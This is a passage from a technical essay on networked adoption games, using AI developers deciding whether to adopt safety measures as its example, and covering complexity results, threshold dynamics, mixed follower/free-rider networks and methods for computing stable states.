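| Non-monotone, begins with 1 0, finitely many ones | 1 0 1 0 0 … | NP-complete | Gilboa; earlier or parallel proofs for some |
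| Other non-monotone patterns with endlessly many ones | 1 0 0 1 1 1 … | Mostly open | |

The endlessly alternating pattern is surprisingly easy to solve, even though it changes direction more often than any other. As on one-way networks, the problem reduces to equations about odd and even numbers, one for each developer. A developer is content exactly when its own choice (1 or 0) and those of its neighbours add up to an odd total. A computer can solve these equations quickly by eliminating one unknown at a time.

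With two-way links, these equations always have a solution. They could fail only if some of them added up to a contradiction, which would require a group with an odd number of developers, each linked to an odd number of others in the group. No such group exists, because adding up each developer's links within the group would give an odd total, but this sum counts every link twice and so must be even. If the pattern instead alternates for a while and then stays at 0, as in 1 0 1 0 0 or 1 0 1 0 1 0 0, the problem becomes NP-complete.

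Non-monotone patterns with infinitely many 1s are still open, except for the alternating patterns and some that existing proofs happen to cover. For example, nobody in Gilboa's network has more than six neighbours, so the entries for seven or more don't matter, and any pattern that begins 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 is hard. Gilboa and Nisan used the same reasoning to cover every pattern that begins with 0 1 followed by twelve 0s. Later work seems not to have gone further. Deligkas and colleagues' November 2025 summary of the literature cites these papers for the classification and nothing newer on infinite patterns.

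Gilboa considers finite patterns more applicable to real problems, but AI safety may be an exception. A company might adopt a measure alone to stand out, drop it when a rival catches up, and adopt it again once it has become the industry norm. Its pattern would look like 1 0 0 1 1 1 and stay at 1, which puts it in the open class. The problem is still easy with this pattern if every developer has at least three neighbours, because universal adoption is then stable. Any difficult cases must therefore include at least one developer with fewer than three.

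### What NP-completeness implies for a particular network

Because the theorem concerns the worst case, it implies very little about any particular network. The proof above settled the six-developer case by hand, and the exact methods in a later section settle somewhat larger cases by computer. Deligkas and colleagues also cite a result by Yang and Wang that the problem can be solved quickly on networks close to a tree. The theorem also doesn't show how often networks lack a stable state, since the proof requires only that some such networks exist and that a puzzle can be encoded in them.

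Until October 2026, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* gave a second reason for pessimism. NP-completeness alone does not establish how slow the best method must be. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a relative of the puzzle above, in which each clause needs at least one true statement. It assumes that every method for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. Gilboa's network grows only in proportion to the formula it represents, so the hypothesis, combined with standard results about 3-SAT, implied that the hardest networks also take time exponential in the number of developers.

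The hypothesis is false. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI announced a method that beats the bound. An internal Claude model found another, described in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The proof checker Lean has verified versions of both results. OpenAI's method works for clauses of any fixed length and takes roughly 2 to the power of *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. That is less than exponential but far more than any fixed power of *n*.

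In a sparse network where no developer has more than six neighbours, whether a developer is content depends on at most seven yes-or-no choices, its own and its neighbours'. One can write this condition as a set of clauses with at most seven statements each. Given the clauses for every developer, the new algorithm can detect in less than exponential time whether the network has a stable state. Gilboa's proof uses this same kind of network. The algorithm also counts solutions, so it would give the number of stable states.

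The new method loses its advantage over checking all 2ⁿ states when a network has enough links. If a developer can have any number of neighbours, its condition no longer fits into clauses of a fixed length, and encoding the count takes extra variables, roughly in proportion to the number of links. Fortnow notes that the refutation gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, for a similar reason. He also points out that refuting the hypothesis does not make the consequences once drawn from it false. Exponential time may still be unavoidable for dense adoption networks, but the hypothesis is no longer a reason to think so.

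NP-completeness is unaffected, since it rests on reductions between problems and not on the hypothesis. A quick method for adoption games would still prove that P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

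The algorithm will not speed up an analyst's computations either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the paper's own settings to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithm does more than exhaustive search. The version with the best bound needs at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, an established technique for solving such formulas in practice.

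### Earlier models with two thresholds

Social scientists studied responses that rise and fall long before anyone classified their complexity. In Granovetter's 1978 model, each person had one threshold, for joining. In 1986, Granovetter and Roland Soong applied threshold models to consumer demand and added a second threshold, at which a person stops buying because too many others have bought, as happens with fashions. In the adoption game, a developer with both thresholds has a pattern such as 0 0 1 1 0.

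Adoption can change irregularly even in a simple case. Suppose everyone in a large population sees what share currently adopts, and all revise their choices at once. Joining thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 50%, and leaving thresholds between 50% and 100%. If 30% adopt now, 60% will adopt next, because three fifths of the joining thresholds lie below 30%. If 60% adopt now, everyone has reached their joining threshold, but a fifth have also reached their leaving threshold, so the share becomes 80%. The table shows two populations that start with almost the same share of adopters.

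| Period | Share adopting, start at 30% | Share adopting, start at 31% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 31% |
| 1 | 60% | 62% |
| 2 | 80% | 76% |
| 3 | 40% | 48% |
| 4 | 80% | 96% |
| 5 | 40% | 8% |

The first population keeps alternating between 40% and 80%. The second started only one percentage point away but has almost abandoned the practice by period 5. A share of exactly two thirds would stay the same, but any small deviation from it doubles each period. Forecasting several periods ahead would require measuring the starting share far more precisely than anyone could.

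*Limited Imitation Contagion on Random Networks* (Dodds, Harris and Danforth, 2012) moves this kind of behaviour onto networks, where people respond to their neighbours instead of the whole population. Its players imitate others but dislike complete conformity. As the average number of links per player increased, the model went through *period doubling*, in which a regular cycle gives way to one twice as long, then four times as long, and so on, a well-known route to chaos. This route depended more on the random structure of the network than on the exact responses of the individuals. In this model, more links make total adoption harder to predict, even though they leave developers better informed about one another.

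In *Dynamical influence processes on networks* (2013), Harris, Danforth and Dodds explained when a calculation like the one in the table is a fair guide. They compared versions of the model in which the network and the responses are fixed with versions in which both vary at random. The two can behave differently, but they behave alike when the network is large and densely linked. For random networks, their theory predicts that the overall share follows a smoothed version of the average response, and their simulations agreed.

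This limits how far the work on chaos applies to a few AI companies. Six developers have only 64 possible joint states, so if they take turns in a fixed order, they must settle or begin to repeat themselves within 64 passes, as the network at the start of this section did after five. Truly irregular swings need a large population, such as the thousands of businesses that build products on top of the leading models. They also depend on everyone reacting at once to the same figure, as in the table, which makes the population overshoot. If people reacted one at a time, each would see the effect of the previous person's choice, and the share would drift towards two thirds and stay close to it.

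## Networks that mix followers and free-riders

Endless switching can also occur when every pattern is monotone, if some patterns rise and others fall. In the smallest case, F, a follower with the pattern 0 1, is linked to G, a free-rider with the pattern 1 0. F wants to do what G does, and G wants to do the opposite of F.

| Current adopters | Next switch |
|---|---|
| None | G joins |
| G | F joins |
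| F and G | G leaves |
| F | F leaves |

After the fourth switch nobody adopts, and the cycle begins again. In each state exactly one developer wants to switch, so no order of moves can end the cycle. Game theorists call this game *matching pennies*.

### Why neither potential works

A link between two adopters adds −1 to the potential if both are followers and +1 if both are free-riders. Neither value works for the link between F, a follower, and G, a free-rider, because F's switches require −1 and G's require +1. No potential function of any form exists for this pair, because four switches in a row bring the pair back to where it started, and the potential would have to fall at each switch yet return to its original value.

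Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016), in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, showed that mixing followers and free-riders is one of the few things that can cause cycles. They proved that networks of only followers, or only free-riders, almost surely settle whatever their shape and thresholds, even if some players move at the same time. If all players always move at the same time, such a network may keep cycling, but only between two states, according to earlier results that Ramazi and Roohi (2022) cite in *Characterizing Oscillations in Heterogeneous Populations of Coordinators and Anticoordinators*. Differences in thresholds are therefore a poor explanation for a longer cycle, and a mixture of followers and free-riders is a better one.

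### An exact test when everyone is linked

Without a potential, a mixed network is not guaranteed to have a stable state, but many still do. For networks where everyone is linked to everyone, Vanelli and colleagues found an exact test for whether a stable state exists, using only the thresholds. As before, *k* is the number of ones at the start of a free-rider's pattern.

Suppose exactly *T* developers adopt. Each adopter then sees *T* − 1 other adopters, and each non-adopter sees *T*. For this to be stable, followers with thresholds below *T* must adopt, and those with thresholds above *T* must stay out. A follower with a threshold of exactly *T* always wants to switch, because it sees too few other adopters if it has adopted and enough if it hasn't. Free-riders with *k* above *T* must adopt, those with *k* below *T* must stay out, and those with *k* equal to *T* can do either. A stable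 state with *T* adopters therefore exists if no follower has the threshold *T* and the developers that must adopt, plus zero or more of the free-riders that can do either, add up to *T*. To find out whether a stable state exists, an analyst only has to check each *T* from zero to the number of developers.

Suppose a network has four developers, two followers and two free-riders with *k* = 1. If both followers have a threshold of one, the network is stable when only they adopt. If both have a threshold of two, it is stable when only one free-rider adopts. But if one follower has a threshold of one and the other a threshold of two, no *T* passes the test. A difference of one in a single developer's threshold may therefore determine whether such a network can settle.

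Vanelli and colleagues also showed that the problem disappears in an infinite population whose thresholds are spread smoothly. In such a population, one player's switch doesn't change what the others see, and some share of adopters is always stable.

In finite populations, the switching may involve only a minority. Ramazi and Roohi describe 42 players who all watch one another. From one starting point, 7 settle on adopting, 26 settle on not adopting, and the other 9 keep switching forever, so the number of adopters stays between 7 and 12. The same population also has a stable state, and the starting point and the order of moves can determine whether the population reaches it.

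### Enough neighbours of one's own kind

On other networks, it matters who is linked to whom. Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026), in *Network games with heterogeneous players*, give three conditions, each of which is enough for a stable state when links are two-way:

1. No follower is linked to a free-rider. Each part of the network then has its own potential, so the switching also ends.
2. Every follower can reach its threshold through other followers and fixed adopters alone. All followers can then adopt and stay content whatever the free-riders do, which leaves the free-riders to settle among themselves. Similarly, all followers can stay out if none could reach its threshold through free-riders and fixed adopters alone.
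3. The free-riders can be divided into adopters and non-adopters who are all content whatever the followers do. The followers then settle around them.

*Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2021) had already proved the second condition for networks without fixed players.

The six-developer network meets the second condition if the large developers P, Q and R are followers with a threshold of two, and the small developers X, Y and Z adopt only if no neighbour does. The state in which only P, Q and R adopt is stable because each has the other two as neighbours. No other state is stable. If no large developer adopts, all the small ones do, and each large one then has two adopting neighbours and joins. If P is the only large adopter, X and Z stay out, so P has no adopting neighbours and drops the practice. If P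 and Q adopt but R has not, R joins them. The other cases follow by symmetry.

Suppose nobody has adopted the measure and the developers take turns in the order P, Q, R, X, Y, Z. In the first pass, the large developers (P, Q and R) do nothing and the small ones (X, Y and Z) join. In the second, P, Q and R join because they see enough small adopters, and then X, Y and Z drop out because they can rely on the large ones. Any other fixed order leads to the same result. When all six developers were followers with this threshold, adoption could not start without committed adopters. Here the free-riders start it without them. However, someone who watched only X, Y and Z would conclude that companies had tried the measure and given it up.

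If the order of turns skips some developers, the network may never reach {P, Q, R}. Suppose Q and R never get a turn. P can join after the small developers do, and then X and Z can leave. P can then leave because it has lost its support, X and Z can rejoin, and the cycle can repeat forever. A random order reaches {P, Q, R} with probability one, because some sequence of moves leads there from every state.

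In other networks, choices may never settle, even under a random order. Suppose each follower matches the majority of its neighbours and each free-rider opposes it. Two groups of four followers, each fully linked inside, have made opposite choices. A ninth follower has one link to each group and one to a free-rider with no other neighbours. The two groups cancel out, so the ninth follower copies the free-rider, the free-rider does the opposite of the ninth follower, and both keep switching forever. It would be stable for all nine followers to adopt, but neither group ever has a reason to change. Arditti and colleagues give a similar example and add a condition that rules out such cases: no split among the followers can be stable, even if each follower's free-rider neighbours do whatever supports its choice. This condition is stricter than necessary, because P, Q and R fail it and still settle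 under a random order.

Swapping the roles shows why followers need one another. Let P, Q and R be free-riders with *k* = 1, and X, Y and Z followers with a threshold of one. If no large developer adopts, no small one does either, and all three large developers want to adopt. If a large developer does adopt, its two small neighbours follow, and it then wants to leave. So no stable state exists. If the small developers have a threshold of two instead, the network is stable when any one large developer adopts alone. That network meets none of the three conditions, so a network can settle even if it fails them all. Cao and Yang proved in 2014 that deciding whether a mixed network has a stable state is NP-hard, so there is probably no quick test that covers every case.

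All of this assumes that developers can see what their neighbours do. Cao and colleagues also studied players who see each neighbour's choice only some of the time and respond to the share of adopters they see. In that case, a single link between a follower and a free-rider rules out a stable state. For example, P might at some point see only X, which has not adopted, and drop the measure.

### Turning thresholds into fixed neighbours

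Companies with many different thresholds are awkward to analyse together. By giving each follower and free-rider some imaginary fixed neighbours, Cao and colleagues convert any mixed game of this type into one with only three kinds of player: *conformists*, who do what most of their neighbours do; *rebels*, who do the opposite; and fixed players.

A follower with *d* neighbours and a threshold of *t* gets 2*t* − 1 − *d* fixed non-adopters if 2*t* − 1 is larger than *d*, and *d* + 1 − 2*t* fixed adopters if it is smaller. P has four neighbours and a threshold of two, so it gets one fixed adopter. It then has five neighbours and needs three adopters for a majority, so two real adopters are enough. The same formula works for free-riders, with *k* in place of *t*. X has two neighbours and *k* = 1, so it also gets one fixed adopter and adopts only if neither real neighbour does.

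The converted game has the same stable states and the same sequences of switches as the original. The method works only if a player's payoff is a sum over its neighbours, which excludes patterns like 1 0 1 0 0.

### Large random networks

Cao and colleagues used the converted game to prove that a very large, sparse random network almost surely has no stable state. They assumed that the average number of neighbours stays the same as the network grows, and that conformists, rebels, fixed adopters and fixed non-adopters are placed at random, each making up a constant share of the players.

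The proof relies on a rebel with exactly three neighbours: a fixed adopter, a fixed non-adopter and a conformist who has no other links. The fixed players cancel out, which leaves the rebel and the conformist playing matching pennies. Since every rebel has some small chance of being in this position, a large enough network will almost certainly contain such a group. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (Pei, Cao and Zhang, 2026) extends the result to many other random networks, provided that enough links join players with a small, odd number of neighbours and that the number of neighbours does not vary too widely between players.

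The theorem is weaker than it sounds because one such pair is enough to rule out a stable state, even if thousands of other players have settled. The network may also have to be enormous to contain one. If the four kinds are equally common, the expected frequency is about one of these groups per 12,000 players when players average four neighbours, and about one per five trillion when they average 16.

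Yet in simulations by Cao and colleagues, with averages of 4, 8 and 16 neighbours, the share of networks that settled fell to about zero as the networks grew to 800 players. The group in the proof is too rare to explain this. Either larger conflicts prevented a stable state, or the simulations, which tried three random starting points per network, failed to find one. Pei and colleagues point out that their simulations, which use a similar method, give only a lower bound on how often stable states exist. The theorem and the simulations are of little use for predicting what happens among a few AI companies that nearly all watch one another.

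### Predicting how many will adopt

When a network never settles, an analyst can still ask roughly how many developers will be adopting at a given time. Cao and colleagues estimate this with differential equations. Let *x* be the share of followers that adopt and *y* the share of free-riders that do. The average follower's share of adopting neighbours is then approximately

*a* × *x* + *b* × *y* + *c*

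where *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares of followers' links that lead to other followers, to free-riders and to fixed adopters. Above one half, *x* rises, and below one half, it falls. A similar expression for free-riders works in reverse. The method treats all developers of one kind as if they had the same mix of neighbours.

The equations can produce a lasting cycle only if there are more than 2√(*mn*) links between followers and free-riders, where *m* is the number of links among followers and *n* the number among free-riders. For example, with 100 links among followers and 25 among free-riders, a cycle needs more than 100 links between the two groups.

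A network can pass this mark without cycling. The six-developer network passes easily because it has six mixed links and none among free-riders. But in its converted form, if all the followers and none of the free-riders adopt, 60% of the average follower's neighbours and all of a free-rider's neighbours are adopters. Neither kind of developer wants to change, so the converted form correctly predicts that {P, Q, R} is stable.

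The predictions are rough. On simulated networks of 500 and 1,000 players, they missed the eventual shares by 16 to 18 percentage points on average. The errors were largest where the equations had two stable outcomes, probably because the simulation and the equations often ended up at different ones.

Cao and colleagues also tried the method on real social networks from 13 Spanish schools, with 3,395 students and 60,566 declared relationships. Students had rated one another from very bad to very good and answered three questions about sharing money. The researchers turned these answers into payoffs for a game in which a player who cooperates loses 1 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 2, and then simulated it. Only three of the schools had both followers and free-riders.

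| School | Students | Followers | Free-riders | Fixed players | Cooperation, simulated | Cooperation, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 223 | 7 | 1 | 215 | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| 2 | 208 | 43 | 2 | 163 | 77.0% | 82.2% |
| 3 | 319 | 47 | 1 | 271 | 75.4% | 80.3% |

The largest gap is 5.2 points, slightly more than the limit of 5 that the paper reports. This result is weak evidence for the method, because 87% of the students in these schools were fixed players and only four students were free-riders. In the first school, the fixed players alone limit the predicted share to between 74.9% and 78.5%. The relationships and preferences were real, but nobody observed whether the students cooperated.

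### What fixed developers change

A developer legally required to adopt a measure is a fixed adopter. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold of each follower linked to it by one, and the *k* of each free-rider linked to it by one. A fixed adopter therefore makes it easier for all followers to adopt together, as in the second condition above, and harder for them all to stay out.

A fixed adopter can end the cycle between F and G, but the measure spreads only if that adopter is linked to F. F then always sees an adopter and adopts, so G stays out. If the fixed adopter is linked only to G, G never adopts, and neither does F.

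The same kind of obligation can also start a cycle. Suppose F has a threshold of two and two neighbours, G and a third developer that never adopts. F stays out, G adopts, and the network is stable. If a new law makes the third developer adopt, F needs only one more adopter, so it starts to copy G. Because G free-rides on F, it does the opposite of what F does, and the two keep switching forever.

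A permanent refusal can be just as disruptive. If P rules the measure out for good in the mixed six-developer network, no stable state remains. Q and R can no longer support each other, because each needs two adopting neighbours and the small developers leave once their large neighbours join. If X refuses instead, {P, Q, R} is still stable. In the network with the pattern 1 0 1 0 0, a refusal by any one developer created a stable state. The effect varies, so an analyst has to recompute the outcome for each network.

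Pei and colleagues give an exact rule for when a stable state exists among conformists, rebels and fixed players who are all linked to one another. If the total number of players is even and at least one is a conformist, the number of conformists plus the difference between the numbers of fixed adopters and fixed non-adopters must exceed the number of rebels. Three conformists and five rebels therefore have no stable state. Adding four fixed adopters creates one, because 3 + 4 is more than 5. Adding two fixed adopters and two fixed non-adopters does not, because they cancel each other out.

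## Running the dynamics and computing a stable state

An analyst who knows the links and the response patterns can either simulate the developers' switching or compute a stable state directly. A simulation also requires an assumption about when each developer moves, which can change the result even with only two developers.

### Choosing who moves when

Suppose developers A and B are linked. The table compares two followers with the pattern 0 1 and two free-riders with the pattern 1 0.

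| Who moves | Two followers, only A has adopted | Two free-riders, neither has adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Both together | A leaves as B joins, then they swap back, forever | Both join, then both leave, forever |
| A first, then B | A leaves, and nobody adopts from then on | A joins, and B stays out |
| B first, then A | B joins, and both keep the measure | B joins, and A stays out |

The same thing happens in larger networks. Suppose all six developers in the worked example are followers with a threshold of two, and P and Q have adopted. If everyone moves together, P and Q drop the practice while R and X adopt it, and the next step reverses these changes. Of the 64 possible starting states, 18 lead to a cycle of this kind. If the six are instead free-riders with the pattern 1 0 0 0 0, 54 starting states lead to a cycle and 10 to a stable state. All 64 would reach one if the developers took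 turns.

Every one of these cycles has exactly two steps. This follows from a theorem associated with Eric Goles and Jorge Olivos. If all developers on a two-way, equally weighted network are followers, or all are free-riders, and they always move together, they end in a stable state or a two-step cycle. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems*, showed how fast free-riders get there, using a potential that covers two consecutive steps at once:

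potential = number of times one end of a link adopts at the earlier step and the other end at the later step − sum of (*k* − ½) over every adoption in the two steps

As before, *k* is the number of ones at the start of a free-rider's pattern. If a developer stays out at step 1 but adopts at step 3, it saw at most *k* − 1 adopters at step 2, so its switch lowers the potential by at least ½. Switching from adopting to staying out has the same effect. The potential cannot fall forever, so eventually every developer repeats what it did two steps earlier.

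With *n* developers and *m* links, this takes at most 8*m* − 2*n* steps, or 60 in the six-developer network. The bound is very loose for large networks. For a real social network with 17,903 members and 196,972 links, the bound is about 1.5 million steps, but simulations with random thresholds took 13.7 steps on average. No run on this network or five others took more than 24 steps.

Developers in the adoption game count their neighbours but not themselves, and a programming mistake on this point can spoil a simulation. Qiu and colleagues generated 20,000 small random games of free-riders, which had an average of 7.26 stable states each. When each player also counted its own previous choice, only 710 of the games had any stable state. An adopter that counts itself, such as the first player in the pattern 1 0 0 0 0, always sees an adopter and therefore leaves.

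### Orders of moves that prevent settling

*Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues, 2018) proves that simultaneous moves can keep players switching forever in any game with at least two stable states where every player always has a single best choice. This can happen even under a *fair* schedule, one in which every player keeps getting turns.

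Their proof calls a state *committed* if every fair schedule leads from it to the same stable state. Suppose two states differ only in A's choice and A moves first in both. A's best choice depends only on the others' choices, so A makes the same choice in both, and the two states become identical. If both were committed, they would therefore lead to the same stable state.

We can turn one stable state into another by changing one developer's choice at a time. If every state along the way were committed, they would all have the same outcome. But the two ends are different stable states, so at least one state in between must be uncommitted. A similar argument shows that a schedule can always give any chosen developer a turn and still arrive at an uncommitted state. The schedule can continue this way forever without reaching a stable state, because every stable state is committed.

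As an application, Jaggard and colleagues consider people who choose whichever of two technologies is more common among their friends. On any network with at least one link, some schedule of updates keeps them switching forever.

The theorem does not imply that such schedules are likely. If all developers are followers, or all are free-riders, and links are two-way and equal, every move by one developer alone lowers a potential function, so a schedule that never settles must keep moving several developers at once. These networks always settle when developers move one at a time in random order, and occasional joint moves by chance do not prevent this.

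Having only one stable state does not guarantee that developers reach it. With the pattern 1 1 0 0 0, the only stable state of the six-developer network is {X, Y, Z}. But if nobody has adopted the practice and all six developers update at the same time, they all adopt it, then all drop it, and keep alternating. Jaggard and colleagues also proved that checking whether a system settles under every fair schedule is PSPACE-complete in general. Most theorists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

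A sensible default is therefore to move one developer at a time, in many random orders, and record how often each outcome occurs. A common deadline, like the one by which six companies agreed to hire auditors, makes simultaneous moves more plausible, so that version is worth running too.

### Checking every state

For a few developers, a computer can check every state and list the stable ones, so an analyst does not need to run a simulation. Six developers have 64 states, thirteen have 8,192, and thirty have about a billion. Thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025, and checking every developer in every state of a network that size takes only about 106,000 steps.

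Checking every state is also manageable for thirty developers. Qiu and colleagues checked every state of their 20,000 games with twenty players each, which together have about twenty times as many states as one network of thirty developers.

Full enumeration works for any mixture of patterns, and for one-way or unequal links. It is impractical for a network that includes thousands of businesses building on the leading models, because each additional developer doubles the number of states.

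### Using the shape of a large network

Many large networks have a structure that makes a stable state easier to compute than you would expect from their size. Suppose thousands of small developers each watch some of the large ones but never one another. Once the analyst fixes the large developers' choices, each small developer has a single best choice. The analyst then only has to check whether any large developer would do better by switching.

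In the six-developer network, this reduces 64 cases to the eight combinations of choices by P, Q and R. With thirteen large companies and 5,000 small ones, it takes about 41 million checks instead of a search through 2⁵⁰¹³ states. *On Parameterized Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Game* (Maiti and Dey, 2020) proves more generally that, if players are never indifferent between their two choices, the search is manageable whenever a small group of players includes at least one end of every link. The method would lose this advantage if the small developers also competed with one another.

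The problem is easy at any network size when everyone is linked to everyone. The earlier test for mixed networks of this kind tries each possible number of adopters *T*. It also works for non-monotone patterns, because only the entries for *T* − 1 and *T* in each pattern matter.

| Entries for *T* − 1 and *T* | What the developer does in a stable state |
|---|---|
| 1 1 | adopts |
| 0 0 | stays out |
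| 1 0 | can do either |
| 0 1 | is never content, so this *T* fails |

A stable state with *T* adopters exists if no developer has the entries 0 1, at most *T* developers must adopt, and enough others can do either to bring the total to *T*. For *T* = 0, every pattern must begin with 0, and for universal adoption, every pattern must end with 1. This is essentially Yu and colleagues' algorithm.

If everyone has the same pattern, the number of 1s before the first 0 is always a stable number of adopters. For example, the pattern 1 0 1 0 0 is stable with one adopter. Maiti and Dey showed that a shared pattern also guarantees a stable state on lines, rings, and networks of two groups with every possible link between the groups and none within either group.

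On a tree, a network without loops, Yu and colleagues work inwards from the ends. Take four developers in a line, A, B, C and D, who adopt when either none or two of their neighbours do. A's only neighbour is B, so A does the opposite of B. If C adopted, B would have no stable choice. If B adopted too, it would see one adopter (C) and want to leave. If B stayed out, it would see two (A and C) and want to join. So C stays out, and D, whose only neighbour is C, adopts. C will stay out only if exactly one of its neighbours adopts. D already does, so B stays out and A adopts. In general, each developer passes the next one a small table showing which of its own choices can work for each choice that neighbour might make. A second pass in the opposite direction then fills in the choices.

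*Treewidth* measures how far a network is from being a tree. To find it, one covers the network with overlapping groups of developers, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. The two developers joined by each link must share at least one bag, and all bags that contain a given developer must form a connected part of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any such arrangement. Trees with at least one link have a treewidth of 1. The six-developer network has a treewidth of 2, with {P, Q, R} as the central bag and {P, Q, X}, {Q, R, Y} and {R, P, Z} attached to it.

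The same table-passing method, known as *dynamic programming*, works on the bags. Each table must now record the choices of everyone in the bag and the number of adopting neighbours counted so far for each. Yang and Wang (2020) proved in *A Refined Study of the Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Games* that this kind of search is quick for any fixed treewidth. However, Maiti and Dey's results suggest that the power of *n* in the running time has to grow with the treewidth, unless the number of neighbours is also limited.

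A network with few links can still be computationally hard. Maiti and Dey proved that the problem remains NP-complete even when every player has exactly three neighbours and there are only two patterns, 0 1 1 1 and 1 1 1 0. An analyst should therefore look at how the links are arranged before counting them.

### Solvers and heuristics

When a network is too large to enumerate and has no helpful structure, the next thing to try is a general-purpose solver, such as a *satisfiability solver*, which looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. Each developer needs one condition for every combination of its neighbours' choices, to rule out the wrong response. A developer with four neighbours needs 16 conditions and one with two neighbours needs four, so the six-developer network needs 60. For developers with many neighbours, extra variables that keep a running count reduce the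 number of conditions.

An *integer-programming solver* works with inequalities. For P, a follower with a threshold of two, the inequalities are

2P ≤ Q + R + X + Z ≤ 1 + 3P

where each letter is 1 if that developer adopts and 0 if not. If P adopts, the sum must lie between 2 and 4, and if P does not, it must be 0 or 1. Non-monotone patterns need one extra variable for each possible count. This kind of solver can also search for the stable state with the most adopters, or the one with the highest value by some other measure.

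Both kinds can prove that no stable state exists, which repeated simulation cannot do. But their running time is hard to predict, and they may not finish on a difficult network.

Yu and colleagues propose a heuristic that always returns a state, though not necessarily a stable one. It runs best-response dynamics several times, keeps the state in which the most dissatisfied player has the least to gain from switching, and starts again from there. They tested it on a Facebook network of about 4,000 people and 88,000 links, with 1,000 simulated games for each mixture of followers and free-riders. When all players were the same type, it always found an exact stable state. In the states it returned for mixed games, no player could gain more than 0.02 by switching, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1.

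These results are encouraging but are only weak evidence about AI developers. People in that network have 43 links on average, so one neighbour's choice probably matters much less to them than it would to a company with four rivals. None of the tests included non-monotone patterns.

Any specialised algorithm is also worth testing against full enumeration on small networks, because mistakes are easy to make. Maiti and Dey found an error in the original version of Yu and colleagues' algorithm for fully linked networks. Yang and Wang found another in Yu and colleagues' proof that the problem is hard for identical players. The proof built a network that was supposed to have a non-trivial stable state only if another network contained a group of a given size in which everyone is linked to everyone. But a looser group, in which each member has the right number of links to the others, was enough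 to produce such a state.

Yang and Wang repaired the proof by starting from a different hard problem, that of deciding whether a network contains a group whose members each have exactly three neighbours inside it. Yu and colleagues have since corrected both mistakes, neither of which affected their main theorem, that the problem is NP-complete when players differ.

### Choosing among several stable states

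If there are several stable states, an analyst can rank them, but the ranking depends on the criterion. With the pattern 1 0 0 0 0, the six-developer network has four stable states, three with two adopters and one with three. Suppose each developer gains 1 if it or a neighbour adopts the measure, and adopting reduces its own payoff by 0.5. The total payoff is 5 with two adopters and 4.5 with three, so the developers as a group do better with two, although the public may be safer with three.

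For a forecast, the payoffs matter less than how often each state occurs. If everyone starts as an adopter and then takes turns in a fixed order chosen at random, the three-adopter state is the most likely outcome.

A regulator that can dictate everyone's choice may not need the result to be stable. Yang and Wang showed that, even without requiring stability, it is NP-hard to find the state with the highest total payoff, and also NP-hard to find the state that is best for the worst-off player. With only a handful of companies, the regulator can find both by checking the list of all states.

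### Changing the network when no state is stable

If no stable state exists, a planner may be able to create one by changing who is linked to whom. Kempe, Yu and Vorobeychik study this approach in *Inducing equilibria in networked public goods games through network structure modification* (2020), which Gilboa and Nisan cite. For example, two companies could add a link by starting to share test results, or remove one by stopping.

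In the six-developer network with the pattern 1 0 1 0 0, adding any one of the six missing links creates a stable state, as does removing any one link. Suppose that developers with five neighbours also stay out when all five adopt. If R and X become linked, R is linked to everyone, and it is stable for R alone to adopt because the other five each see one adopter and stay out. If X and Y become linked instead, it is stable for Q, X, Y and Z to adopt. Both changes can stop the switching, but the second can leave four adopters instead of one, so a planner should compare the resulting states before choosing a link.

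### Mixed and approximate equilibria

An analyst can also relax the definition of a stable state. In a *mixed equilibrium*, each developer adopts with a certain probability, and none can do better on average by changing its own probability. Every finite game has at least one such equilibrium. For example, the one-way ring of three free-riders has no stable state, but if adopting costs half as much as the measure is worth, it has a mixed equilibrium in which each adopts with probability one half, so the chance that nobody adopts is one in eight. Such probabilities are harder to interpret for a company that makes the decision only once.

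Mixed equilibria always exist, but they can be hard to compute. The relevant class, *PPAD*, contains search problems that always have a solution, and nobody knows a quick method for the hardest of them, called PPAD-complete. To prove that approximate equilibria are hard to find, researchers often start from *generalised circuits*, systems of simple calculations whose results feed back into one another. The task is to find values between 0 and 1 that satisfy every calculation to within some error.

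Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, showed that this task is PPAD-complete for any fixed error below one sixth and quick to solve from one sixth upwards. Previously, researchers knew only that it was hard below one tenth and easy from one half. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that for small enough errors the task remains hard even if a small share of the calculations may fail completely. A manuscript generated with an OpenAI model and released in October 2026 proposes a proof. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos showed that the task becomes easy if more than a fifth of the calculations may fail.

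They also applied their methods to the pattern 1 0 0 0 0 on one-way networks. Their algorithm first settles the clear cases. A developer adopts if it watches nobody, or if everyone it watches is sure to stay out, and it stays out if it watches anyone sure to adopt. All the others adopt with the same probability. If each developer watches at most two others and adopting costs half of what the measure is worth, no developer can gain more than about 0.058 of the measure's value by deviating. If developers can watch any number of others and adopting costs anything less than the measure is worth, the limit is 4/27 of that value, or about 0.15.

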